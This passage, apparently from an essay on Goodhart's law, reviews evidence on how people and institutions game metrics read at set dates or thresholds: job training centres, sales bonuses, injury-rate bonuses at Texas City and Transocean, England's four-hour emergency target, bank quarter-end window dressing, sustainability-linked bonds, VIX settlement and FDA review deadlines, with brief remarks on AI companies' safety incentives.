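Actual centres behaved much like this. They closed unemployed trainees' files sooner when the training ended in the last three months of the fiscal year, and sooner still if the centre was far above or far below its standard. A trainee's need for help doesn't depend on how her centre's average compares with a target, so this is hard to see as an effort to serve trainees better.

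Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, asked whether the timing only affected the bookkeeping or also did harm. They used data from a randomised trial at 16 centres that let some applicants enrol and kept others out of the programme for 18 months. They found that training raised earnings less at the centres that timed their files most. Centres were also more likely to cut training short in June, and people trained in June gained less from it. Courty and Marschke conclude that staff took time away from training to manage the files.

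Bad management could also explain the differences between centres, since a badly run centre might both train people poorly and spend its time on the figures. The June results are harder to explain that way, because a badly run centre should be no better in March than in June.

In 1990 the Department of Labor began to replace the old metric with measures taken three months after a trainee left. Two of these counted weeks worked and earnings over the whole three months, so a single lucky day mattered less. The change appears to have encouraged centres to offer more intensive training, the kind that raises long-run earnings. But staff also adapted to the new date. In Courty and Marschke's 1994 telephone survey, nine of the eleven administrators who answered this part said their case managers had begun to monitor people until the three months were up. Some centres paid for childcare, transport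 or clothing during that time, and some pressed employers to keep a trainee until the third month. All of the administrators said they no longer contacted the trainee after the third month.

In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke (2004) used the same programme to test a way of detecting gaming without observing it. They estimated the correlation between a metric and the programme's true goal before and after the metric began to count towards awards. Gaming should lower that correlation once the metric counts, and they found some evidence that it fell. This is close to a direct test of Goodhart's law. An AI company could try something similar with a safety score if it also had a better measure of safety that nobody's pay depended on.

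### Salespeople who mainly worked harder

At a Fortune 500 company that makes and sells office equipment, lump-sum bonuses seem to have largely had the effect the company wanted. Its salespeople earned about half their pay through commissions and bonuses. They could earn a bonus for each of the first three quarters and a much larger one for the full year. The records of 2,570 salespeople from 1999 to 2001 contain each person's quota and monthly revenue, so researchers can see how close someone was to a bonus before the final month of a quarter, what she sold in that month and whether her sales fell in the next one.

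In December, the average salesperson brought in about 62,000 dollars more than usual. In January, she brought in about 6,000 dollars less than usual, a shortfall small enough to be chance. Even if the whole shortfall came from sales moved forward into December, it would explain only about a tenth of the December increase. The quarterly bonuses produced smaller increases and no clear fall afterwards. People with almost no chance of a bonus didn't sell more at the deadline, which fits the prediction that a cliff gives them little reason to try.

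These estimates account for customers' buying habits. The company also sold through about 800 independent firms, which had no comparable reason to concentrate sales at the end of a quarter. Their sales rose then too, so part of the seasonal pattern came from customers.

The same company's data look quite different when averaged across each sales force. In an analysis of those averages that includes only the full-year bonus, sales fall more in January than they rise in December, as though salespeople had only moved sales from one month to the other. When the analysis also includes the quarterly bonuses, the January fall offsets 41 per cent of the December rise. With data on individual salespeople, that share drops to about 10 per cent.

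Part of the discrepancy comes from how normal sales are calculated. Suppose a sales force sells 100 units in an ordinary month, 130 in March, June and September, 150 in December and 95 in January. An analyst who overlooks the quarterly bonuses averages the ten months other than December and January and takes 109 as normal. December then looks 41 above normal and January 14 below, so borrowing from January seems to account for about a third of the December increase. Against the true normal of 100, December is 50 above and January 5 below, so borrowing accounts for a tenth.

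Company sales totals can also hide shifts in the timing of orders. If one salesperson brings a 50,000-dollar order forward to reach her quota and a colleague who has already met his quota delays an order of the same size, the company's sales for the month don't change. Oyer's company-level results could therefore overstate or understate borrowing.

Salespeople at the office-equipment company may also have found it unusually hard to shift the dates of their sales. Managers met each salesperson at least once a month to review every prospective sale, and many of the managers had personal contacts among the customers. Customers also seem to have bought when their own budgets allowed. The test looks for a fall in orders only in the month right after the deadline, so it could miss orders pulled forward from later in the year.

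More sales in the final month don't necessarily mean more work over the year. At a Fortune 500 maker of contact lenses, salespeople appear to have slacked off early in each pay period and made up for it near the end, rather than shifting the dates of customers' orders. For a sales target, this may do the company little harm. A safety team that did the same would leave known faults unfixed for months, until a push in December.

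Few of these studies could assign pay schemes at random. *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank, 2020) did so at 294 car dealerships. Some received a sales bonus in advance and had to return it if they missed the target, while others received it afterwards as usual. The advance payment appears to have had sizeable negative effects, although the estimates are somewhat imprecise. Psychologists' work on loss aversion suggests that people work harder to avoid losing money they already have, but Pierce and his co-authors show that the threat of a loss can also do harm by giving people a stronger reason to game the target.

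These results may differ in large part because some people had more control over the date than others. Software salespeople could offer a discount to get a customer to sign earlier, and training centres could pick any day in a 90-day window. The office-equipment salespeople had less control, because their customers had their own budgets and their managers knew about every deal. By inference, an AI safety team that decides when to run its own test and when to release a new feature is more like the training centres.

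### Shares that vest on a set date

Companies often pay executives partly in shares that vest on dates fixed years in advance. For an executive who plans to sell as soon as she can, the share price is the metric and the vesting date is when it is read. The payout is linear, but she still gains if the price is high that day and falls later.

In principle, a share price is a better metric than a year's profit because, as Courty and Marschke point out, it also reflects the later profits that investors expect. This works only if investors can tell what the company is giving up. Suppose a chief executive has a million shares vesting in March and cuts research by 20 million dollars in the first quarter, which raises profit before tax by the same amount. If investors take this as a sign of a healthier business and the share price rises by two dollars, she makes an extra 2 million dollars by selling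 at once. The lack of research hurts the company only later.

In 2017 Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen reported evidence of such cuts. Growth in research and capital spending fell in the quarters when more of a chief executive's shares and options were due to vest. Boards had set most of those vesting dates several years earlier, so they probably didn't choose them to match the company's investment prospects in that quarter. The cuts weren't necessarily wasteful, since an executive under pressure might drop bad projects as well as good ones.

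Outside investors can't easily see the benefits of spending on safety testing either, so an AI company's executives could have the same reason to trim it shortly before their shares vest. This is an inference from how other companies treat research spending.

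## What happens when the number being paid for is about safety or health?

An injury count is easier to manipulate than a sales figure, because a worker can lower it just by not reporting a sprained wrist, while a salesperson who moves a January order up to December still needs a real order. The usual American measure is the total recordable incident rate, the number of work injuries and illnesses needing more than first aid for every 200,000 hours worked. About 100 full-time employees work that many hours in a year, so a factory of 100 people with three such injuries in a year has a rate of 3. If one of the three treats a burn at home and tells nobody, the rate falls to 2.

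The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed manufacturers in 2010. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) estimates that 22 per cent had rate-based programmes, which reward workers for few reported injuries, and 14 per cent had behaviour-based ones, which reward actions such as pointing out a hazard. Nearly three-quarters of the rate-based programmes rewarded workers for having no reported injuries. Customers may add to the pressure to keep reported injuries low. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38 per cent of those asked by potential customers for their injury rates had a rate-based programme, compared with 13 per cent of those not asked.

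A bonus for zero injuries is a cliff payout, and it puts the most pressure on people to hide injuries late in a good year. Suppose a factory promises each of its 100 employees $100 for a year without a reported injury. If a woman hurts her back on 20 December, in a year with no earlier reports, reporting it costs her $100 and her colleagues $9,900 in total. In February the same report would have cost them less in expectation, because somebody else would probably have been hurt by December anyway. Once anyone has reported an injury, the bonus no longer gives people a reason to hide the next one.

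Several of the more than 50 experts and officials whom GAO interviewed thought that such programmes discourage reporting, especially when the injury is minor, the reward is large and the whole team would lose it. There is little research on whether they are right. GAO found six studies of incentive programmes from 2001 to 2011, and only two examined reporting. Neither found an effect, but one covered only behaviour-based programmes, and the other relied on nurses' impressions of how often people at their workplaces in two states reported injuries.

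Three more of the six studies found that injury rates fell under incentive programmes. This is hard to interpret because the rate would also fall if workers hid their injuries. Researchers can rarely see workers' medical records, so they can't identify those who didn't report an injury, and GAO's review doesn't estimate how many injuries go unrecorded because of bonuses. The closest evidence is about a penalty rather than a bonus. Morantz and Mas found signs that drug tests after accidents at a large retail chain discouraged workers from reporting minor, easily hidden injuries.

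Better safety management can raise a factory's recorded injury rate. Three of the four studies that looked at the question found that workers were more likely to report injuries where the employer took safety seriously and talked about it openly.

### What American law allows

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, uses employers' injury records to decide which sites to inspect, so hiding injuries also misleads the government. In 2016 it issued a rule forbidding employers to retaliate against employees for reporting an injury or illness. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs* (2018), OSHA suggested in the explanation published with the rule that incentive programmes were generally suspect.

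OSHA softened this two years later without changing the rule. In *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs*, a memorandum to the agency's regional heads, Stille (2018) wrote that an employer may withhold a bonus because of a reported injury if it has taken "adequate precautions" to make sure workers feel free to report. A written promise not to retaliate may not be enough, particularly when the lost reward is substantial. Stille suggested rewarding workers who identify unsafe conditions, training all workers in their right to report, and checking how willing they are to do so. The memorandum overrides OSHA's stricter 2016 guidance and was still on the agency's website in August 2026. American employers can therefore pay bonuses for a low injury rate, as long as they counter the pressure this puts on workers not to report injuries.

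### Few injuries, then an explosion

An injury rate can mislead even when everyone reports honestly. In 2004 BP's chief executive praised the company's refinery in Texas City, Texas, for its "best year ever" in safety, because few workers had been hurt. That year, audits, equipment reviews and incident investigations found major failings in how the refinery controlled its dangerous processes, but BP did not correct them. In March 2005 an explosion killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. CSB's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016), by the federal board that investigates chemical accidents, uses the case to distinguish two kinds of safety.

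Personal safety concerns falls, dropped tools and other common accidents that usually hurt one person. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which are rare but can kill many people at once. Goggles and handrails help prevent the first kind of accident but do almost nothing to prevent the second, which requires measures such as inspecting old pipes and planning how to shut down a unit. According to GAO, Texas City tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness. Those bonuses gave nobody a reason to inspect a pipe. An independent panel found in 2007 that workers there had also feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. Some injuries may therefore have gone unreported, but even a complete injury count would have missed the main danger.

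The CSB lists other plants with the same history. A refinery in Anacortes, Washington, won a national safety award for its injury record a few weeks before an explosion killed seven workers in 2010. The list shows that a low injury rate is no assurance against a disaster. It can't show whether plants with few injuries are more likely to explode, because it leaves out those that had few injuries and no explosion.

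### Transocean's bonus for 2010

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico when the well blew out on 20 April 2010. The explosion and fire killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. A year later the company told shareholders that 2010 had been the "best year in safety performance in our Company's history", according to ENR's *Executives of Firm in Gulf Oil Spill Get ‘Safety’ Bonuses* (2011). Its executives received bonuses partly on that basis.

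Transocean (2011) told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in a letter that each component of the formula paid between 0 and 200 per cent of its share of an executive's target bonus.

| Component | Weight | Target | Result | Points of target bonus paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable incident rate | 12.5% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0 (11.9 by the formula) |
| Potential severity rate | 12.5% | 38.0 | 35.4 | 16.8 |
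| Cash flow measure | 50% | $1.05 billion | $226 million | 0 |
| Net cost of new rigs | 10% | $685 million | $792.6 million | 0 |
| New computer system | 15% | Training, launch date and reliability | Above target | 28.0 |
| Total | 100% | | | 44.8 |

A death counts as one incident in the incident rate, the same as a cut that needs stitches. Transocean's workforce put in 40.4 million hours in 2010, so each incident raised the rate by only 0.005, and nine deaths raised it by about 0.045. That increase took roughly 3 points off an executive's target bonus on the published payout scale, about a tenth of what the computer system added.

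The potential severity rate scores each incident by the harm it could have done, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death. This improves on a simple count of injuries, because a heavy pipe that falls and misses everyone can still score 30. But the scores for 2010 totaled 7,133, and nine deaths would account for only 270 of that even if each were scored separately. The manager responsible for the rig also filled in the report that set the score, although the company reviewed it.

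Both measures are based on incidents that have already happened, so a worn-out safety barrier that hasn't yet failed doesn't affect them. CSB found no mention of process safety or major hazards in the bonus formula. The formula could have included how often oil, gas or water forced its way into a well, which drillers call a kick, or how fast the crew reacted. But a bonus based on kicks would have needed better records. On 8 March, six weeks before the blowout, the Deepwater Horizon's crew was slow to react to a kick in the same well. BP's rules required an entry in its incident system, but nobody made one, and the BP manager in charge of the well team said he hadn't known about the requirement.

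Even Transocean's claim that 2010 was its best year depended on a change in its counting rule. It originally recorded a severity rate of 34.0 for 2008, which is better than the 35.4 for 2010. In 2009 it stopped making allowance for mitigating factors, and under the new method the 2008 figure would have been 43.5. The new method was stricter and may well have been sensible.

The board's pay committee could override the formula, and it was most lenient in the year with the most deaths. In 2008, when two employees died, it cancelled the safety part of the bonus. In 2009, after four deaths in different regions within a short time, it cancelled the whole bonus. For 2010, after nine deaths, it followed the recommendation of the chief executive, Steven Newman, and cancelled only the half of the safety payment that depended on the incident rate. Newman received a total bonus of $374,062, ENR reported.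 After a public outcry, the executives donated their safety bonuses to the families of the dead.

In September 2009, Newman, then Transocean's president, wrote to senior managers that the indicators they reported had "nothing to do with actually preventing accidents". CSB criticizes the company for paying for a kind of safety that had little to do with blowouts, but it doesn't show that the bonus made anyone on the rig take a risk.

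### England's four-hour target

England's target for emergency departments, by contrast, seems to have benefited patients even though staff clearly distorted their decisions to meet it. From 2004 the government required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and in 2010 it lowered the share to 95 per cent.

The case against the target is strong. Bevan and Hood report that some hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring them, and that some left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of dealing with them in time. The clock started only when the patient came in, so this improved the figures while tying up ambulances that other people might have needed. Bevan and Hood also cite a study in which the number of patients leaving the department peaked right at four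 hours, which the target explains much more easily than the patients' medical conditions do.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, asked whether that peak helped patients. They used records of 24.7 million visits to 184 English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. By then, a hospital that missed the target in a given week could pay a fine of about 300 dollars for each late patient, more than twice what it earned from the average patient.

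The target applied everywhere, so Gruber and colleagues had no hospitals without it to compare. They assumed it made no difference to waits shorter than three hours or longer than about six hours and forty minutes, and drew a smooth curve through the numbers of patients with those waits. They used the curve to estimate how many patients would have left at each time in between without a target. More patients than estimated left just before four hours, and fewer left just after. Patients in the affected range left 21 minutes sooner on average, and those who left within four hours only because of the target left about an hour sooner.

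Part of the rush was wasteful. Patients who left in the hour before the deadline were 4.6 percentage points more likely to be admitted to a ward than they would otherwise have been. These extra admissions did not clearly increase procedures or days in hospital, so many seem to have served mainly to meet the deadline, but they raised what the government paid for inpatient care by about 5 per cent.

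But deaths within 30 days fell by 14 per cent among the patients affected, or about four deaths per thousand patients. Gruber and colleagues estimated the cost at $43,000 per year of life saved, cautiously assuming that the benefit lasted only a year.

Faster care explains the fall in deaths better than the extra admissions do. The target shortened waits most for patients with the most dangerous diagnoses, and their deaths fell most, although their admissions didn't rise more than other patients'. Deaths also fell by about as much when the wards were full and hospitals had less room to admit people just to meet the deadline.

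False records probably don't explain most of the peak. Gruber and colleagues checked the final digits of the recorded times, because too many would end in a 9 if staff often wrote 3 hours 59 minutes for patients who left later. They estimated that staff had miscoded fewer than 1 per cent of records. Many hospitals also narrowly missed the target and paid the fines, which would be odd if changing the times was easy. The test wouldn't catch invented times with varied endings, but inventing times couldn't have caused the fall in deaths, which was measured from national records that hospitals don't keep.

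The result depends on Gruber and colleagues' assumption that the patients hurried by the target were otherwise like those who still waited more than four hours. The two groups matched in age and in how many came by ambulance. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would tend to make the true benefit larger than the estimate.

The comparison also keeps the hospital, staff and computers the same and removes only the target, so it can't measure what the whole policy did after 2004. It leaves out people whose operations hospitals cancelled, and it can't measure time spent in an ambulance outside. This account and Bevan and Hood's can both be right, since Bevan and Hood's evidence comes mostly from the target's first years, when hospitals could prepare for a known measurement period. According to managers and doctors whom Gruber and colleagues interviewed, hospitals were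 trying to meet the target every day by 2011, so they had less reason to save the effort for one part of the year.

Later evidence gives some support to the idea that long waits cause deaths. *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* (Black, 2022) describes an analysis of two years of complete English data, which found more deaths among admitted patients who had waited much longer than four hours. Black was arguing against NHS England's plan to abolish the target. Open Forum reported that a study of 16 Australian hospitals found a four-hour target reduced overcrowding, but its effect on deaths within 30 days was unclear. New Zealand chose a less strict limit, and its hospitals invested in short-stay units and in moving patients on faster. Admission rates there didn't change much, according to the Health Research Council of New Zealand, so a waiting-time target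 doesn't have to lead to unnecessary admissions.

### Deaths counted at 30 days

Thirty days is itself a cutoff, and faster care might only have postponed some deaths until after it. Gruber and colleagues therefore also counted deaths within 90 days and within a year. The number of deaths avoided shrank only slightly, so most of the patients saved in the first month were apparently still alive a year later. As a share of all deaths, the number avoided fell to about 3 per cent, mainly because many more patients had died of other causes by then.

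Nobody paid these hospitals for low 30-day mortality, but a surgical unit that earned a bonus for it would have a reason to delay deaths past day 30 as well as prevent them. In a hypothetical case, a patient is dying on day 27 after heart surgery, and the doctors wait until day 31 to talk with the family about ending life support. The death is then left out of the figure, though the patient has gained only a few more days on a ventilator. Researchers could look for this by checking whether deaths dip before day 30 and jump just after it, and whether the same happens in hospitals that report over a different period. Counting deaths at 90 days as well would remove most of the temptation, because doctors can rarely keep a dying patient alive for two more months.

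### Why the waiting time did better than the injury rate

The biggest difference between waiting times and injury counts is that a shorter wait can itself protect a patient. Someone with a severe infection benefits from early treatment even if the doctor hurried only because a screen was flashing. An injury count can fall because someone left a sprain off a form, which makes nobody safer. At Texas City and on the Deepwater Horizon, even real reductions in the measured injuries did little to reduce the danger that killed people.

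A patient's wait is also harder to hide than a worker's injury. By 2011 most English emergency departments had computers tracking every patient's wait, and several members of staff could see each one. The weak point was arrival, when a hospital could delay starting the clock. An injured worker may be the only person who knows about a minor injury, and can choose not to report it. Deaths are the hardest to conceal, but they are usually too rare to be much use for judging one workplace's safety in a single year.

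Who records the figure seems to matter less than these two things, at least in these cases. English hospitals recorded their own waiting times, much as employers record their own injuries, and the target still appears to have saved lives. Self-recording does the most damage when the event is easy to hide or has to be judged, as when a Transocean manager scored how bad an incident on his own rig could have been.

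If anyone is paid for safety results, this favours paying for measures of hazard over counts of past harm. A drilling crew's reaction time to a kick resembles a patient's waiting time, because reacting faster prevents blowouts whatever the crew's motive. Similarly, the time an AI company takes to fix a known fault may be a safer basis for pay than its count of incidents, though this is an inference from drilling and medicine.

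Hazard measures also fail when nobody collects them or when people can produce them with little effort. The CSB found that BP's 2009 safety report for the Gulf of Mexico had a line for overdue inspections and tests but gave no numbers for them. Transocean required every worker on the rig to hand in a card each day describing a safe or unsafe practice. Some hesitated to write down anything serious because they feared someone would be punished, and the daily quota filled the system with needless observations. According to the crew, safety meetings dealt with the number of cards handed in rather than their contents.

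## What happens when a contract or a rule reads a figure on a set date?

Banks can change their figures faster than hospitals or drilling crews can, because a bank can shed billions of dollars of loans one day and take them back the next. Bank regulators watch the leverage ratio, which is a bank's capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first) divided by its total exposure (roughly everything it has lent or invested). A bank with a higher ratio can absorb larger losses relative to its exposure.

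A bank with $40 billion of capital and $1,000 billion of exposure has a capital-to-exposure ratio of 4 per cent. If it sheds $200 billion of exposure for one day, its ratio that day is 5 per cent, and a regulator who reads the ratio only on that day will think the bank safer than it usually is. If the regulator instead averages exposure over the quarter's 62 or so trading days, the ratio is 4.01 per cent, because the one-day cut lowers average exposure by only about $3 billion. European banks calculate the ratio from their positions at the end of each quarter and American banks from averages over the quarter, according to *What Happens on Quarter-Ends in the Repo Market* (Bostrom, Bowman and colleagues, 2025).

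### Borrowing that disappears for a few days

Banks can easily cut their repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a bank's trading arm, known as a dealer, sells government bonds for cash and agrees to buy them back at a slightly higher price, often the next day, so the deal works like a loan secured on the bonds. Dealers often lend the cash to hedge funds in the same way. Since both loans can end overnight, a dealer can let them lapse just before the end of the quarter and start again just after.

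Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, used confidential daily records from one large part of the American repo market from July 2008 to July 2014. On a typical day, borrowers had pledged about $1.7 trillion of securities. On the last day of a quarter, the total was about $170 billion lower, and foreign banks' dealers accounted for nearly all of the drop.

| Home of the dealer's parent bank | Typical repo borrowing | Change on the last day of the quarter | Change as a share |
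|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | $856 billion | −$151 billion | −18% |
| Japan | $43 billion | −$9 billion | −20% |
| United States | $725 billion | −$11 billion (could be chance) | −2% |

This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the reading date. All the dealers traded in the same market on the same days, so a holiday or a general shortage of cash should have affected the Americans too. But American banks had to report averages for the quarter as well as figures for its last day, while foreign banks reported only the last day. European dealers' borrowing fell at the end of all 24 quarters that Munyan examined, while American dealers' borrowing fell in 11 and rose in 13. The Europeans made no such cut at other month-ends, when companies also have wages and bills to pay but banks had no quarterly figures to report.

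The fall seems to have come from dealers choosing to borrow less, rather than from lenders withdrawing their money. Money market funds, which are among the main lenders, did lose some cash to their own investors at quarter-end, but less than a tenth of the amount by which repo borrowing fell. The funds also had nearly $20 billion that they couldn't place anywhere, and foreign dealers didn't have to pay more to borrow, as they would have if cash had been scarce. Among European dealers, those whose parent banks had less capital cut their borrowing more. Each extra percentage point on the parent's capital ratio was associated with a cut about $755 million smaller.

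American and foreign banks differ in more than their reporting rules, and Munyan allows that these other differences may contribute. But an explanation that leaves out the reading date would have to account for all three findings: the quarterly pattern, the idle cash and the link with thin capital.

The cuts also affected other people. Dealers sold bonds to customers in the last days of the quarter and bought them back at the start of the next. They mostly cut borrowing against the safest securities, which are the easiest to sell and buy back. This made banks look safer for a day but left the borrowing that remained in the market slightly riskier on average.

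A decade later, Bostrom and colleagues at the Federal Reserve found that foreign banks were still making quarter-end cuts, which had stayed remarkably stable over three years. In September and December 2024, a benchmark repo rate rose by as much as 25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) relative to the rate the Federal Reserve pays on similar loans. Some dealers now also move their lending into a clearing house as the quarter ends, because accounting rules let them subtract what they borrow there from what they lend. This shrinks their reported balance sheets, although they may be lending just as much. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that the leverage ratio is the only cause, because the behaviour appears to be older than the current ratio and now also occurs at some month-ends.

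### The score that sets extra capital

Regulators require extra capital from banks whose failure could damage the global financial system. They set the amount by scoring each large bank on 13 indicators, including its repos and derivatives, and most of these are year-end figures. The score puts the bank in a band, and moving up a band raises its capital requirement by between 0.5 and 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. This is a cliff payout that rewards banks for staying below a boundary. For a bank with €500 billion of risk-weighted assets, scoring just under a boundary instead of just over it lowers the requirement by at least €2.5 billion.

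Banks might trade less in late December because their customers are on holiday, and several other rules also use year-end figures. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, used the bands to separate these causes from the effect of the extra capital rules. A bank near a boundary can save a lot of capital with a small cut, while a bank in the middle of a band can't, and neither has a reason to cut more than the other because of Christmas. The study followed 70 of the largest banks from 2010 to 2022. Before the extra capital rules took effect in 2016, the two groups behaved much alike at year-end. Afterwards, the banks near a boundary cut their derivatives significantly more than the others.

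Naylor and colleagues attribute about half of the year-end fall in derivatives, or some €30 trillion, to the score. That figure is the face value used to calculate payments, which is far larger than the money at risk, but it is still about 5 per cent of the world total. The response is large for such a small incentive, since these derivatives make up less than 7 per cent of the score. The results for repos were in the same direction but less robust.

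The distortion also harms banks that don't take part. Scores are relative, so when one bank shrinks its figures for a day, the other banks' scores go up. Naylor and colleagues cite an estimate that year-end cuts lowered capital requirements for up to 13 banks between 2014 and 2020, and kept three of them off the list of important banks.

The Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that sets international banking standards, called the practice "unacceptable" in 2018. The next year it required banks to disclose daily averages for repos and similar deals alongside the quarter-end figures in their leverage ratio reports. Its *Global systemically important banks* (2024) proposed averages for the capital score as well, so that banks would report each balance's average over the year instead of its value on the last day. The committee preferred daily averages, because a cut on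 any single day would then change the score too little to be worth making. It also asked about month-end and quarter-end averages, which are cheaper to collect. Under a quarter-end average, a bank could still lower its score by cutting balances on four days a year, though each cut would have only a quarter of the effect of a cut under the year-end rule.

The committee also considered exempting some hard-to-value items from daily averaging, but warned that banks might then concentrate on those items. Three financial industry associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, objected that the proposal did not rest on "robust evidence" of window dressing. The difference between banks near a boundary and banks far from one weakens that objection, although the two groups may have come to differ in some other way after 2016.

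The Basel Committee published final amendments on 16 October 2026, two and a half years after the proposal, and opened a wider review of the scoring method the same day (Basel Committee, 2026). National regulators still have to put such standards into their own rules. In the United States, the Federal Reserve proposed its own version earlier in 2026. It would average indicators that banks now report for a single date and reduce the jumps between bands.

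### Bonds that cost more after a missed target

A sustainability-linked bond is a private contract that uses the same kind of reading. The issuer, which is the company borrowing the money, picks a target, such as lower carbon emissions, and a date for checking it. If the company misses the target, the bond's coupon, or annual interest, goes up for the rest of the bond's life. If it meets the target, the coupon stays the same.

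The Italian electricity company Enel sold the first of these bonds in 2019 and became the largest issuer. The coupons on several of its bonds depended on how much carbon dioxide its power stations emitted per kilowatt-hour in 2023. Enel missed its target of 148 grams, emitting 160, and the coupons rose by 25 basis points. Enel said it had burned more coal than expected because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *Small miss for Enel, big step for the sector*. The miss affected five bonds worth €5.75 billion and dollar notes worth $4.75 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). The extra interest comes to about €14 million and $12 million a year.

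Investors had warning that Enel would miss the target. In October 2023 a research group, the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute, judged it "highly unlikely" that Enel would reach it, according to Bloomberg's *Top Issuer in $250 Billion ESG Bond Market Risks Trigger Event*. By then Enel could do little about it, because the figure was measured over the whole year. If its stations had averaged 163 grams over the first ten months and produced the same amount of power every month, they would have needed to average 73 grams in November and December to meet the target. A bank whose figure was read only on 31 December would have had until that day to change it.

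A power company could also improve the figure by selling a coal station to a competitor that keeps it running. The sale would lower the company's own emissions per kilowatt-hour without changing total emissions. Enel reported a miss and paid, and nothing in the episode suggests that it manipulated its result.

The penalty may have been too small to influence Enel. IEEFA, a research institute that studies energy finance, called the extra interest insignificant to the company's finances. Enel had also linked bank loans to the same target, including a €13.5 billion credit line, but the penalty on those was only five basis points (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). On the credit line, that would have cost Enel less than €7 million a year, even if it had drawn the full amount.

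The contract also leaves investors better off when the company misses its target. On the day Enel confirmed the miss, one of the affected bonds did better than a comparable Enel bond with no link to the target. IPE, a magazine for pension investors, quoted one investor's concern that such events could weaken companies' motivation to meet their targets. Investors who earn more after a miss have little financial reason to press the company to meet its target, though some buy these bonds because they care about emissions.

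Enel's target was hard enough to miss, but when Bloomberg News looked at more than 100 of these bonds in 2022, it found that most had targets that were weak, irrelevant or already met. A company with such a target doesn't need to game the reading, because the contract already makes the target easy to meet. It may even profit, since Julian Kölbel and Adrien-Paul Lambillon estimated in *Who Pays for Sustainability?* (2022), using data from the market's early years, that issuers saved more through lower interest than they stood to lose from the largest possible penalty.

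Issuers can also weaken the penalty by choosing a late date. Consider a ten-year bond of €1 billion with a step-up of 25 basis points, or €2.5 million a year. Missing the target costs the company six years of extra interest, or €15 million, if the contract reads the figure after four years, but only €2.5 million if it reads the figure after nine. An early repayment clause can reduce the cost to nothing, unless the repayment price includes the penalty. *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, a 2022 World Bank paper by Imtiaz Ul Haq and Djeneba Doumbia, examines late dates and early repayment as ways for issuers to escape the consequences of a miss.

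Other cases are less clear than Enel's. The Polish refiner PKN Orlen had to pay more on two bonds, according to GlobalCapital, a financial news service. The bonds' target was a rating of Orlen's environmental and social record, so whether Orlen met it depended on another company's judgement. The Anthropocene institute put the chance of a penalty for San Miguel Industrias, a Peruvian issuer, at 50-50 because the company had published so little about its progress.

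### Trading on the morning of settlement

Some financial contracts turn a reading into money with no judgement at all. The VIX is an index of how much investors expect American share prices to swing over the next 30 days. A VIX future is a bet on its level on a set Wednesday morning, and pays $1,000 for every point by which the settlement value differs from the agreed price. A trader who has bought 10,000 futures earns another $10 million for each extra point. If she can push the value up by Δ points at a cost of *C* dollars, her profit from doing so is

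10,000 × 1,000 × Δ − *C*.

Half a point is worth $5 million to her, so she comes out $3 million ahead even if she loses $2 million on the trades that move the figure that far. The payout is linear, so there is no threshold she has to reach. She is tempted because she has a large position in one market and a much smaller market determines the reading.

Here the smaller market is an opening auction for options on the S&P 500 share index. An option is the right to buy or sell at a fixed price, called the strike. The VIX formula uses out-of-the-money options, which would be worthless if their owners had to use them immediately. It divides each option's price by the square of its strike, so an option to sell at a very low strike gets a large weight relative to its price. The formula also stops adding options once it reaches two strikes in a row with no bids, so one tiny bid can bring several more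 options into the calculation.

John Griffin and Amin Shams, in *Manipulation in the VIX?* (2018), found that trading in S&P 500 options jumped at VIX settlement, but only in the out-of-the-money options that the VIX formula uses. It jumped more in the options with the most influence on the result, including those near the point where the formula stops counting options.

Griffin and Shams concluded that the evidence fitted manipulation better than two innocent explanations for trading at that moment. The first is that someone who used VIX futures as insurance loses it when the futures settle, and may replace it by buying the same options in the same proportions as the index. The second is that traders may gather at the auction because other traders will be there, which makes large orders easier to fill. Griffin and Shams tested both explanations by comparing options to buy with options to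 sell and by tracking how many options remained outstanding around the settlement. They also looked at a similar European contract that settles on an average over half an hour, and found no comparable jump.

Cboe, the exchange that runs the VIX, rejected the claim of manipulation and said the paper was based on a misunderstanding of how the futures and options relate to each other. The paper's statistical evidence makes manipulation likely, but it doesn't identify a trader who held VIX futures and bought options to move the price. The European comparison is the most useful part for someone writing a contract, because the two products are very similar but have very different settlement procedures.

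### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Public agencies also work to deadlines, and some agreements between AI companies and governments now set them. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency agrees to finish most of its reviews on time. The deadline for an ordinary new drug was initially 12 months and later 10, while urgent drugs had a 6-month deadline. The FDA's metric is the share of applications it decides by the deadline. A refusal counts as a decision, so reviewers can meet the deadline without approving anything, but a refusal brings complaints from the company and waiting patients.

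Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), found that once the FDA had review deadlines, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. Their odds of later getting a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so these estimates are very uncertain, and the true ratio for withdrawals could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8.

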